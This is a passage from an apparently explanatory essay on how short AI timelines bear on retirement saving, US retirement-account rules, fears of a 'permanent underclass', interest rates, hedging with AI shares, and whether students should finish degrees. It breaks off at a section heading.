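In the simplest case, savings keep their value but don't grow (*R* = 1), the person is perfectly patient (β = 1), and γ = 2. If an ordinary future is certain, they save half their income and live equally well in both periods. If *p* is 50%, the ratio is the square root of one half, about 0.71, and they save 41% of income. Under the Forum rule they would save 25%.

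The gap arises because the rule treats every dollar of savings as equally valuable. People who save less are poorer if they do grow old, so each extra dollar is worth more to them then. Someone who follows the rule at 50% and reaches an ordinary old age has a third of the living standard they had while working, compared with 71% if they save the amount that is best in the model. The rule is exactly right at 50% only if γ is about 0.63, which means that halving a person's spending makes an extra dollar only about one and a half times as valuable to them. For most people the increase is larger. At γ = 1 the best level of saving is 67% of normal, and at γ = 4 it is 91%.

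The gap between the rule and the model widens as *p* falls. As calculated earlier, someone with a five-year median and some doubt about it would put the chance of an ordinary future 30 years away at 14%. The rule cuts this person's contributions to about 14% of the normal amount, but in the model they still save about 55%.

These results depend heavily on assuming that the person has no other income in old age. Most Americans will have Social Security, the state pension. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, puts the average benefit for a retired worker at $2,095 a month, or $25,140 a year. That is a fifth of the pay of someone earning about $125,000 and two-fifths for someone earning about $63,000. The table shows the model's results with a pension of each size, using γ = 2. Each figure is a share of what the same person would save if an ordinary future were certain.

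| Chance of an ordinary future | Forum rule | Model, no pension | Pension worth 20% of pay | Pension worth 40% of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 74% | 60% |
| 14.4% | 14% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 5% | 0% |

A person with a guaranteed income can save less, because being wrong about short AI timelines would hurt them less. The rule is too cautious in the bottom right of the table. It works tolerably well for some people, but it can't be used to identify them because it ignores how much they dislike poverty and what else they will have to live on.

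Under the model, it can also be reasonable to stop saving altogether, as some people have. If Soares's even odds over ten years came from a constant annual hazard, the chance of an ordinary future 30 years away would be 12.5%. At γ = 2, saving nothing would then be the best choice for anyone whose other retirement income will be at least 35% of their pay. Someone who will receive the average Social Security benefit meets that threshold if they earn up to about $71,000. But they would be accepting a one-in-eight chance of living on $2,095 a month in old age, with $203 of that going to the standard Medicare premium. At γ = 4, which represents a stronger aversion to that outcome, saving nothing is best only if the chance of an ordinary future is below about 1.6%.

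Someone who shares Schrager's outlook and gives a 95% probability to futures in which savings matter should save about 1% less. Schrager can ignore extinction in a retirement plan, but Soares can't, because he thinks it is more likely than she does.

Several of the model's other assumptions also matter. Savings are worthless in the model if transformative AI arrives before retirement, although they might be worth more than usual to someone who has lost their job. The person also reaches the end of their working life in every future, but on a five-year median much of that working life is in doubt too, which favours spending sooner even before retirement. The model also leaves out growth in savings. If savings double by retirement, and β is one half so that β*R* is still 1, a 50% chance of an ordinary future cuts saving to 78% of normal instead of 83%. Finally, the person in the model decides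 only once, while a real saver can change their contribution every year as evidence comes in.

A commenter on the Forum post raised a different objection to saving, one that would apply even if nobody had invented AI. If personal identity is only psychological continuity, the seventy-year-old who spends the money is to some degree a different person, and saving for them is a little like saving for a stranger. In the model, this corresponds to a low β.

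### Kaufman changes his mind

In 2024, Kaufman was still saving for retirement because he thought his choices mattered most in an ordinary future. He has since moved much of the way towards Soares's position. In 2025, he and his wife gave away 81% of their income by drawing on ordinary savings, while still putting about $51,000 into retirement accounts. In May 2026, he concluded in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that the retirement contributions should stop too. He reasoned the same way as before, but now thought the chance of an ordinary future was getting pretty small.

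He put the chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%. He divided this into 10% for futures that go very badly, 10% for very good ones, and 35% for strange ones that are neither, but asked readers not to put much weight on the breakdown.

His decision is less risky than it sounds. If the couple used savings to pay off the house, they would have about $1 million left. Withdrawing 4% of that a year and renting out parts of the house would bring in roughly $100,000 a year before tax. This puts them near the right-hand side of the table, with a large income in old age whatever they do now. Kaufman is also donating the money rather than spending it on himself. He believes that donations made before very powerful AI arrives could help prevent a disaster, so a dollar given now is worth far more to him than a dollar of present spending is in the model.

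One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post had much smaller savings than Kaufman, felt slightly anxious reading it, and thought a more solid retirement plan might be wiser than pushing to donate more. Another pointed out that a couple who give away 80% of their income while their net worth rises are close to being able to retire. The couple's net worth rose 18% in a year, after inflation, because of stock returns. Kaufman thought the largest risk to his plan was a bad but survivable future, and doubted that moderately higher savings would help much in that case.

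### What a mistake costs

Someone who saves $10,000 at the end of each year for ten years, at an assumed return of 7%, will have about $138,000. If they leave it invested at the same return for another twenty years, it will grow to about $535,000. An employer match of 50 cents per dollar would raise the ten-year total to about $207,000.

In return, the person who stopped had up to $100,000, before tax, to spend over the decade. Someone who stops paying into a 401(k) but invests the same money elsewhere loses only the tax advantage and the employer's contribution. Many people with short timelines do this because they dislike locking money away until they are nearly 60.

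Retirement savings are easier to withdraw early than they look. The 10% penalty on early withdrawals applies only before age 59½, and the IRS, the US tax authority, waives it in many cases. A worker who leaves an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can draw on that employer's 401(k) without penalty. So can a terminally ill person, or someone with very large medical bills. The owner of an individual retirement account (IRA), which people open for themselves, can withdraw up to $10,000 without penalty for a first home. Either kind of account allows one penalty-free emergency withdrawal a year, of up to $1,000. A younger person can also avoid the penalty by taking a series of roughly equal payments based on life expectancy, but with a workplace plan they must have left the employer first.

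Workers pay income tax on traditional 401(k) money when they withdraw it, whereas they pay tax on Roth money before contributing it, and the growth is normally tax-free. Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that a Roth 401(k) often beats an ordinary investment account even for people who doubt they will ever retire. They can move the Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA and withdraw their own contributions with no tax or penalty. This works because the extra 10% tax on early IRA withdrawals applies only to the part that counts as income, as the IRS's *Topic no. 557, Additional tax on early distributions* explains.

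Suppose an American who pays 24% income tax sets aside $10,000 of pay and then needs it almost at once, before it has grown.

| Where the money goes | What the owner gets back |
|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | $7,600 |
| Traditional 401(k), no employer match | $6,600 |
| Traditional 401(k), no match, but the owner's tax rate has dropped to 12% | $7,800 |
| Traditional 401(k) with a 50% match | $9,900 |
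| Roth 401(k), moved to a Roth IRA, no match | $7,600 |

A retirement account with an employer match leaves a worker with more money than saving outside the account, from the first day, provided the employer's share already belongs to the worker. Without a match, the account is still slightly better if the worker withdraws the money in a year of low income, such as one spent retraining. A Roth account does at least as well as saving outside it, as long as the owner withdraws only contributions and leaves any growth in the account.

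The case for a traditional account is weak without an employer match. How soon its tax advantages outweigh the early-withdrawal penalty depends on how the alternative is taxed. At a 7% return, a traditional account takes about 14 years to catch up with an ordinary account if the ordinary account's growth is taxed at 15% every year, and about 31 years if the 15% is paid only once, when the owner sells. For someone with a five-year timeline, no match and no prospect of a low-income year, the ordinary account or the Roth is better.

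Kaufman lists some advantages unrelated to age. Bankruptcy law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in retirement accounts, creditors who win a lawsuit generally can't reach a 401(k), and means tests for public benefits tend to exclude these accounts. Such protections are useful in the disorderly future that many people with short timelines expect. He also warns that some employers don't allow current employees to make early withdrawals, and he advises against using such an account for a house deposit needed soon. These options for early withdrawal are all specific to the US. A British saver generally can't touch a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028, so the worry about locking money away is more justified there.

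### Savings for something other than old age

An older LessWrong post advised people in their twenties to forties to plan only for the next 20 years, because money saved for any later date would buy almost nothing they needed. Most commenters thought the author had misunderstood what savings are for. One argued that investing for ten years is nearly the same as investing for forty, since the owner can always spend the money sooner. Others said that a person with large savings could leave their job to work on AI alignment for a few years, or move to another city without worrying about what their house sold for. If they lost a job to automation, they could take time to think instead of rushing to retrain for an occupation that might disappear a year later. One commenter thought the habit of living on much less than one earns was valuable in itself, because it makes a sudden drop in income easier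 to bear.

These uses all fall within the period that short timelines leave open, so the formula for retirement saving doesn't apply to them. A reserve for 2028 keeps most of its value even for someone who thinks an ordinary 2056 is very unlikely. But it needs to be accessible, and the $1,000 emergency exception won't cover much. Many people who hear Musk's advice have no such reserve. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months of expenses set aside, and fewer than half could cover a bill of $2,000 or more from savings.

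The subject came up again on LessWrong on November 18, 2026, after that month's shorter forecasts, when Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether readers had stopped saving, cut their hours or started on their bucket lists. The first two replies were against these changes. One argued that fear of a permanent underclass is a reason to avoid falling into it, not to save less, and that there is no point in hurrying through a bucket list unless superintelligence will take the opportunities away. People who expect extinction do expect to lose those opportunities. The other commenter was being more careful with money than before, to get through the strange times ahead, and wrote that even someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them.

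People do need a plan, but it could include a pause in contributions. If nearly all the danger falls within the next two years, a person can stop contributing for that time and start again if they survive. At $10,000 a year and a 7% return, someone 32 years from retirement who skips the first two years ends up with about a seventh less than if they had kept contributing. The pause becomes expensive if, after two years, the forecast moves back by another two and they don't start again.

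## Could short timelines be a reason to save more?

If AI replaces human labour and the income goes to whoever owns the machines, savings could be all a person has to live on. People who argue for saving less assume instead that transformative AI will make savings useless.

Businesses pay wages today because they need people as well as capital, such as factories, software and data centres. Once AI can do nearly every task more cheaply than people, businesses can spend that money on computing power instead. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that hardware such as chips and robots then becomes the scarce input, and its share of all income rises towards 100%. Few people own much of it. The paper cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares,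 where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI argues that money would buy results more reliably than ever. At present, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because exceptional talent is rare, hard to recognise and often not for sale. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX overtook it with far less money. After AGI, anyone who can pay for the chips can copy an AI that does a researcher's work. People without money could then no longer get ahead through talent and hard work, and whoever held capital when AGI arrived would keep their lead.

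Laine thinks a basic income could still keep everyone comfortable, and his best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and living off AI instead of oil. So his argument is more about rank and influence than about having enough to eat. He accepts that the argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. But he would be sad if a reader responded by taking a job in quantitative finance, because he thinks these years may be the last in which an ambitious person can change much.

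The same reasoning that led to saving less shows when saving more would be right. Let *q* be the chance of a future in which wages vanish but savings keep their value, and suppose savings are worth *v* times as much to a person there as in an ordinary future. Saving more than usual makes sense if

*q* × (*v* − 1) is greater than the chance that savings will be worthless.

Someone who gives 60% to extinction or abundance, and thinks savings would be worth five times as much in a future without wages, should save more than usual only if *q* is above 15%. In the earlier example *q* was 10%, so that person should still save slightly less than usual, though much more than if they had ignored the jobless future.

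### The permanent underclass

In a 2026 New York Times essay reprinted by CuencaHighLife, Jasmine Sun traces the word "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers left behind by postwar automation. In the new version, people must build their wealth before AI and robots can replace them. Moneywise, citing the New Yorker, traces the current fear to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and notes that it is also a running joke on Silicon Valley meme accounts.

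These conversations involve unusually large amounts of money. *is 500k in sf the permanent underclass* (2026) describes a viral post by Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Das wrote that roughly 10,000 people who had worked for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia could now retire, while people earning less than $500,000 could work all their lives and never have enough money to do so.

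Some people have responded by working more. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* links the idea of a permanent underclass to founders and engineers who work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* calls the theory another bad reason to work harder than ever. Qureshi, in the introduction to an interview with Sun, lists the wish to escape a permanent underclass among the motives of people who build advanced AI, so some people who fear this future are helping to bring it about. Others have become discouraged. Das described people who wondered why they should work for "peanuts" in a job that might not exist in a few years.

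These accounts come mostly from one industry in one part of California, and they don't show how many people have changed their behaviour. There is even less evidence that ordinary households are buying AI shares to avoid falling into the underclass. High share prices are consistent with that motive, but also with buyers just hoping for a profit.

A short deadline also limits what extra saving can do. Someone who earns $80,000 a year and saves an extra 10% of it for five years, at a 7% return, will have about $46,000 more. That could pay for a year or so between jobs, but it won't move anyone into the class that owns the machines. This may be why people who accept the idea turn to startups, sometimes instead of a degree, since startup shares usually end up worthless but occasionally make someone rich.

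### A race to own AI labour

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which every household expects to lose its wages to AI and knows that its wealth will determine what it gets in return.

In the model, transformative AI arrives after an unknown number of breakthroughs, and each month there is some chance of the next one. Maresca sets these chances to match two forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, a forecasting website. This gives a probability of arrival for each of the next 60 years, plus some chance that transformative AI never arrives. Households revise these probabilities each year that it doesn't arrive.

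When it does arrive, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but it now belongs to whoever controls the AI. If a household has wealth *k* and the average is *K*, its share of AI labour is proportional to

(*k*/*K*)^λ.

The number λ measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, which earns what the household's own work would have earned. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. At very high values, the richest households get nearly all the AI labour.

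This gives people a new reason to own capital. A dollar of it earns the usual return, and it also brings a slightly larger claim on everything AI labour will earn if AI arrives next year. In the model, money lent to someone else brings no such claim. Lenders therefore demand extra interest to make up for what they are missing:

interest rate ≈ return on capital + strategic premium.

The premium rises with the chance that AI arrives soon, with λ, and with the value of future AI wages. Without the premium, everyone would try to borrow without limit to buy capital.

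All households in the model start with equal wealth and the same beliefs, so they all give up consumption to save more and, as in a prisoner's dilemma, none gets ahead. Their extra saving also lowers the return on capital, because each additional machine adds less when there are already many, but interest rates stay high because households keep trying to out-save one another. The table shows interest rates in the first year.

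| How much wealth counts | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| More than in proportion (λ = 2) | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Much more (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the increase comes from letting wealth count at all. The effect on saving is even larger. With λ at 1, households initially save around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. With λ at 0, they save less than they would without AI and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. So a household that expects a boom could reasonably save either more or less, depending on who it thinks will receive AI's wages.

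Households don't all share these beliefs, so someone who saves early could get ahead, at least until others start saving too. But this helps a poor household only if AI labour depends only moderately on wealth. Suppose a household with a tenth of the average wealth doubles it. If λ is 1, its AI labour rises from 10% of the average to 20%. If λ is 4, it rises from at most 0.01% to at most 0.16%, so the household gains almost nothing from its sacrifice. Incomes that grow by 30% a year double in under three years, so even a household with a modest share would eventually be better off than it is now. Extra savings would matter most in the first few years and for relative position afterwards.

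### What interest rates reveal

If most people with money expected any of this soon, it should show up in long-term interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give a formula for the effect described earlier, in which the prospect of either doom or a boom raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). In its simplest version,

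real interest rate ≈ ρ + *m* + γ*g*,

where ρ is impatience, *m* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and γ is risk aversion. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%. Growth of 30% implies 31%, and growth of 2% with a 10% annual chance of extinction implies 13%.

They tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. That is only a correlation, drawn from overlapping periods, but they also found the same link using changes in surveyed growth expectations and surges in valuable patents. Inflation forecasts for 89 countries gave similar results. None of this history includes anything like 30% growth, so applying it to transformative AI is a long extrapolation.

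Real rates have risen since the pandemic, when they were deeply negative. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year US rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks the rise is probably due more to central banks fighting inflation, though borrowing for data centres is probably adding to it. A Reuters columnist gave more weight to AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expects to total $7.6 trillion over five years, but also blamed an oil shock.

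A 2.75% rate is hard to reconcile with very short timelines. Suppose lenders value money as usual in an ordinary future and consider it worthless otherwise. The five-year median used earlier leaves a 1.6% chance of an ordinary future in 30 years, and lenders who believed that would want about 15% a year. If a rival forecast led them to raise the chance to 14%, they would still want nearly 7%. Even if the whole 2.75% were compensation for this risk, it would imply a 44% chance of an ordinary future. Halperin thinks the rate rules out a confident expectation of 30% or even 10% growth soon, but doubts anyone could use it to detect an expectation of 5%.

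It is less informative about the fear of being replaced. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a revision of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

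On the simple theory, this would mean investors reacted to impressive new models by expecting slower growth, or a smaller chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations. Rich investors may put their gains from AI into safe bonds. Faster growth may make US government debt look safer, although the price of insurance against a US default moved little. Or people who live on wages may expect to be poorer even as the economy grows.

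Maresca developed this last explanation in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the new model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Blockworks explains that workers without access to riskier investments save desperately as their wages come under threat. Meanwhile, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

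The 2025 model produced very high interest rates by treating everyone alike, while the 2026 model produces very low ones because it separates workers from investors. Low rates are therefore good evidence that few wealthy investors confidently expect extinction or shared riches soon, but many people could still fear losing their livelihoods. Rates also reflect people's views in proportion to their money, so they give little weight to people with little to invest, who have the most to fear from a permanent underclass.

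### AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears being replaced by AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this strategy. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.

In each year of the model there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow, the dividend on an AI share becomes 3.2 times as large, compared with only 1.2 times for other shares. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs money. With the risk aversion Chen assumes (γ = 4), an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after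 the leap as before.

Investors bid up the price of AI shares to get this protection. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times. At 0.1% a year, the gap nearly disappears, with prices of 10.4 and 9.8 times. The gap also narrows if the leap might kill everyone, because investors can't benefit from the shares if they are dead. If a leap has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times their dividend.

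At those prices, AI shares yield 3.8% a year in dividends and other shares yield 7.5%, so a household that buys AI shares as insurance and holds them for decades without a leap will earn less than it would have from other shares. After a leap, $10,000 of AI shares would pay about $830 a year more than before. A household that used to spend $60,000 a year would lose $15,000 a year, and replacing that from the extra dividends alone would take about $180,000 of AI shares.

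Even a rich household can't insure itself fully, because much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet. Chen finds that most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear if anyone could buy these private stakes. More companies may list on the stock market, but nobody can buy shares today in a company that will be founded in 2029.

### When owning capital would not help

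These arguments for saving more all weaken if governments share out the gains. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or paying a basic income out of taxes on it. Chen models a huge leap in which the economy grows tenfold but the typical household's consumption halves. The model suggests that a 30% tax on AI owners would leave that household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. Someone who had saved hard would then have given up years of spending for protection they didn't need, and might pay the tax as well.

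Laine doubts that this will happen on a large scale. He points out that great reductions in inequality have historically come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and that a government has less reason to look after citizens when it no longer depends on their work. He also expects few countries to extend payments to foreigners, which would make private savings more valuable to people in countries that own little AI.

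But that reasoning about governments also undermines the case for saving. A share is a claim that courts enforce, and a government that can ignore unemployed citizens can probably ignore small shareholders too. Growiec and colleagues mention that AI itself might end up administering the gains. Savings would protect their owner only if the people or systems in control refused to share with those who own nothing but still honoured claims on an index fund. That is possible, since property rights have survived many changes of government, but it requires more specific conditions than the phrase "permanent underclass" suggests.

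AI shares could also crash just as people lose their jobs. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo from June 2028 in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and companies respond by replacing more of them. The stock market fell around the time the memo spread. Halperin wasn't convinced that spending could collapse like this, because whatever the economy produces is income for somebody. But his objection is about the whole economy, and particular shares could still fall. Varghese points out that competition may lead companies to pass their savings from AI on to customers through lower prices, so workers could lose their jobs without shareholders gaining much. Chow and colleagues add that even a boom could lower share prices, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

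An end to the investment boom would be especially hard on people who work in AI. An engineer at an AI company who also invests in AI shares could lose salary, unvested stock and savings all at once. A translator who owns the same shares is better protected, because if AI succeeded well enough to replace them, their shares would probably rise in value.

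## Is it worth starting or finishing a degree?

A degree pays off sooner than a pension but costs more at the start, because a full-time student gives up most of a year's wages for every year of study. Shifting someone's AI timeline by a few years can therefore change whether a degree is worth it.

In August 2025, Forbes wrote about students who had left elite universities because of AGI. One of them, Alice Blair, enrolled at MIT in 2023 and came to fear she might not live to graduate. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Blair thought most paths to AGI would end in human extinction, had become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, and had no plans to return to MIT. She was still doing that work a year later, when she co-wrote the August 18, 2026 issue of the center's *AI Safety Newsletter*. She says on her LessWrong profile that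 she also writes a newsletter on machine learning safety. If she had stayed at MIT, she would now be in her final year.

According to *No Fate But What We Make* on elmerdata.ai, Adam Kaufman left his physics and computer science degree at Harvard and went to work full-time on preventing AI from behaving deceptively at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Is there a wave of dropouts?

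That blog describes a "rare dropout wave" at Harvard and MIT, but two names are too few to show one. Students were leaving Harvard long before the present AI boom. In 2013, Fox Morone, in *Harvard Dropouts Pursue Startups*, counted 682 students on leave, some of whom had been gone since the 1970s. More than 40 people in each entering class had no diploma after six years, so a dozen extra departures a year over AGI would be hard to notice.

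People who skip or leave a degree because of short AI timelines would not show up in national figures. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) put the number of US students at 18.6 million, up 1% in a year. The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) showed almost no change in the total this autumn (+0.2%) and slightly more undergraduates (+0.6%), with small falls among 18-year-olds (0.7%) and people aged 21 to 24 (0.8%). Master's enrolment fell 3.7%, but The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) points to cost and new limits on federal graduate loans as well as uncertainty about AI in technical fields.

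Barshay (2026) argues more generally in *Americans may have soured on college* that opinions of college have changed much more than behaviour. In Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of enrolled adults had considered withdrawing in the previous six months, but they most often blamed stress and mental health, followed by cost.

### How long a degree takes to pay for itself

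Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had helped run its AI safety club, made an economic case to Forbes for leaving college. He argued that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens an already short career by a year. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

The subtraction is correct, but a degree also raises pay in the years that remain. Suppose a student has *n* years of study left and AI will take over their work in *T* years. Count money in years of a non-graduate's pay. Someone who leaves now earns *T*. Someone who finishes earns (1 + *r*) × (*T* − *n*), where *r* is the graduate premium, and pays fees of *f* for each year of study. The two come out equal when

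*T* = *n* × (1 + *r* + *f*) / *r*.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* gives median weekly pay in 2025 for full-time American workers aged 25 and over. Those with only a bachelor's degree earned $1,578, 49% more than the $1,062 earned by those with some college but no degree. At these rates, a student with two years left and no fees would make up the pay lost while studying 6.1 years from now, in early 2033, so finishing pays off only if AI takes over later than that. If fees are half a year's pay (about $27,600) for each year of study, breaking even takes 8.2 years. For school-leavers deciding whether to start, the relevant comparison is with workers who have only a high school diploma, who earned $966 a week. The premium is then larger (63%), but it takes four years to get.

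These calculations assume the date is known. With a constant annual hazard, as in the earlier examples, a degree breaks even at a much shorter median, because the career and its premium might last for decades. Without fees, the break-even median is *n* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*).

| Years of study left | Date certain, no fees | Date certain, fees of half a year's pay | Median if uncertain, no fees | Median if uncertain, same fees |
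|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 6.1 years | 8.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 4 (starting now) | 10.3 years | 13.5 years | 5.7 years | 7.9 years |

Under Jurković's forecast of five or six years, a student in the final year should finish in every case. A student with two years left should leave if the date is certain, but should stay, even with fees, if five or six years is only a median. Starting a four-year degree roughly breaks even at best and is a poor investment with fees. His argument is much stronger against enrolling than against finishing, and it depends on more confidence about the date than most forecasters have. Someone who takes the November forecasts of 2027 or 2028 seriously might still leave with two years to go. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If that is a firm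 deadline, there is time only for the final year.

The deadline in this calculation is when graduates stop earning more than other people. That could come well before AI takes over all work, if it replaces analysts before electricians, or years after a forecaster's date for AGI. A computer science student who was thinking of dropping out started an Effective Altruism Forum thread called *How do I plan my life*. One reply warned against treating the forecast on a popular Metaculus question as a date for the end of work. That question would be settled once an AI passed four hard tests, none of which requires it to act coherently for weeks or to replace a plumber or a middle manager.

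The premium is uncertain too. Some people who finish degrees would have earned more than those who don't anyway, which is especially likely at MIT or Harvard. If the degree itself causes only half the gap, a student with two years left and no fees needs 10.2 years instead of 6.1. The New York Fed also put unemployment among recent graduates at about 5.7% in early 2026, and 41.5% were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

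But the pay gap is wider among younger workers. Michigan Future found that people aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree earned a median of $70,770 in 2024, compared with $41,560 for those with some college and no degree. That 70% premium would cut the wait to 4.8 years, although the figures include part-time workers and people with advanced degrees.

### What else a student gives up

One commenter in the same Forum thread strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out, unless they have an excellent outside option. The commenter was finishing a doctorate that they suspected AI would soon be able to do, but still thought a degree might become a stronger signal to employers. When every applicant can use AI to do well on a work test, the test no longer separates good applicants from weak ones, so employers may rely on credentials instead. This is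 plausible as long as employers are still hiring juniors, but AI that can do the test may also be able to do the job.

Whether a student has a good job to go to often matters more than the timeline. A student who leaves for a good job at 20 may already earn a graduate's salary, in which case finishing the degree has no financial benefit, however long the timeline. With nothing arranged, they would earn a non-graduate's salary, or nothing for a while, and only a very short timeline would justify leaving. Blair and Adam Kaufman both went to organisations doing the work they cared about.

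College also doesn't have to take up all of a student's time. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a computing student in Atlanta who had finished one year wrote that their engagement with university had fallen from about 65% in the first semester to 40% in the second as AI safety work took over. They expected it to fall to about 15%, or one class, in the next. For this student, staying enrolled would take far less time than two or three years of full-time work. A commenter suggested an easier major, which might take only 15 hours a week. In the calculation above, a student with two years left and no fees who could earn half a normal wage while studying would need only 4.1 years.

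The commenter called a respectable degree a good insurance policy in case timelines turn out longer. They had also found college "super fun" and sometimes thought of doing an MBA to get some of that back. Short timelines make enjoyment more important, because higher pay comes after graduation, when it may be too late, while students get friends, ideas and free afternoons straight away. Among students who expect the world to end in four years, those who enjoy university have less reason to leave than those who hate it.

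### Taking leave instead of dropping out

Many universities let students take a leave of absence and come back. *Young Entrepreneurs Put College on Hold* (Guan and Jain, 2011) reported that Harvard students could return and finish their degrees after an indefinite absence. Policies differ, so a student considering leave may want to ask about the deadline for returning and what would happen to a scholarship, visa or loan.

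Taking leave is valuable because dropping out by mistake costs far more than finishing by mistake. If a 21-year-old with two years left drops out for good and the future turns out to be ordinary, they would earn about $990,000 less by age 64 at the median figures, before tax and fees. If they finish instead, and AI takes over all work on graduation day, they lose two years of a non-graduate's pay, about $110,000, plus fees. Taking a year's leave and then returning costs about $27,000 in an ordinary future, because it replaces one year of graduate pay with one year of non-graduate pay. That is a modest price for a year to try a job and see what AI does, and an example of the option value described earlier. But the student has to go back, and someone who has got used to a salary and a new city may not.

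Some people finish their degrees despite short timelines. In *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, Jiao (2026) writes about finishing a degree at the University of Chicago after a year in Berkeley, while worrying that AI would destroy humanity. On a museum visit with a history class, an archaeologist joked that she dreamed of seeing her notebook on display in a hundred years. Jiao first thought it was crazy to expect the profession to last that long, then felt admiration for someone who had learned to read embalming recipes off ancient jars.

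### Three reasons to leave

Some students leave to help prevent a catastrophe, and for them lifetime pay is the wrong measure. What matters is how much more they can do now than after graduating. The Atlanta student listed short timelines, the quality of the teaching, and more time for projects among the reasons to go, along with the chance to move to Berkeley or Washington, where much of the AI safety community works. Against leaving, they wondered whether one year of undergraduate study had prepared them for a very hard problem, and admitted that their belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled". A friend replied that the work most in demand did not need deep technical training. If so, leaving early costs little, but the student should want an actual role before going. (A doctorate, a common route into technical safety research, takes longer still.)

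Others leave to get rich before AI takes away the chance. Landymore mentions the many students dropping out to join AI startups. According to Bloomberg's *MIT Seeks to Unleash Faculty and Student Startups Amid AI Boom* (2026), MIT is looking for ways to make it easier for students and staff to start companies, partly because students have asked it to. A startup usually needs several years before its shares can be sold for much, so a student who expects AI to replace all human work by 2029 has a weak case for leaving to found one in 2027. The case is better for someone who expects AI companies to do well for ten years and who can return to their degree if the startup fails.

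Despair is the worst reason to leave a degree. A student who stops attending because nothing seems to matter gets neither the degree nor the benefits of doing something else, and loses daily contact with other people at a bad time. A high chance of extinction reduces the expected later benefits of a degree, but it doesn't make a year spent alone any better. Such a student needs help with the despair before deciding about the degree, and taking a leave of absence is much safer than withdrawing.

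### Younger people

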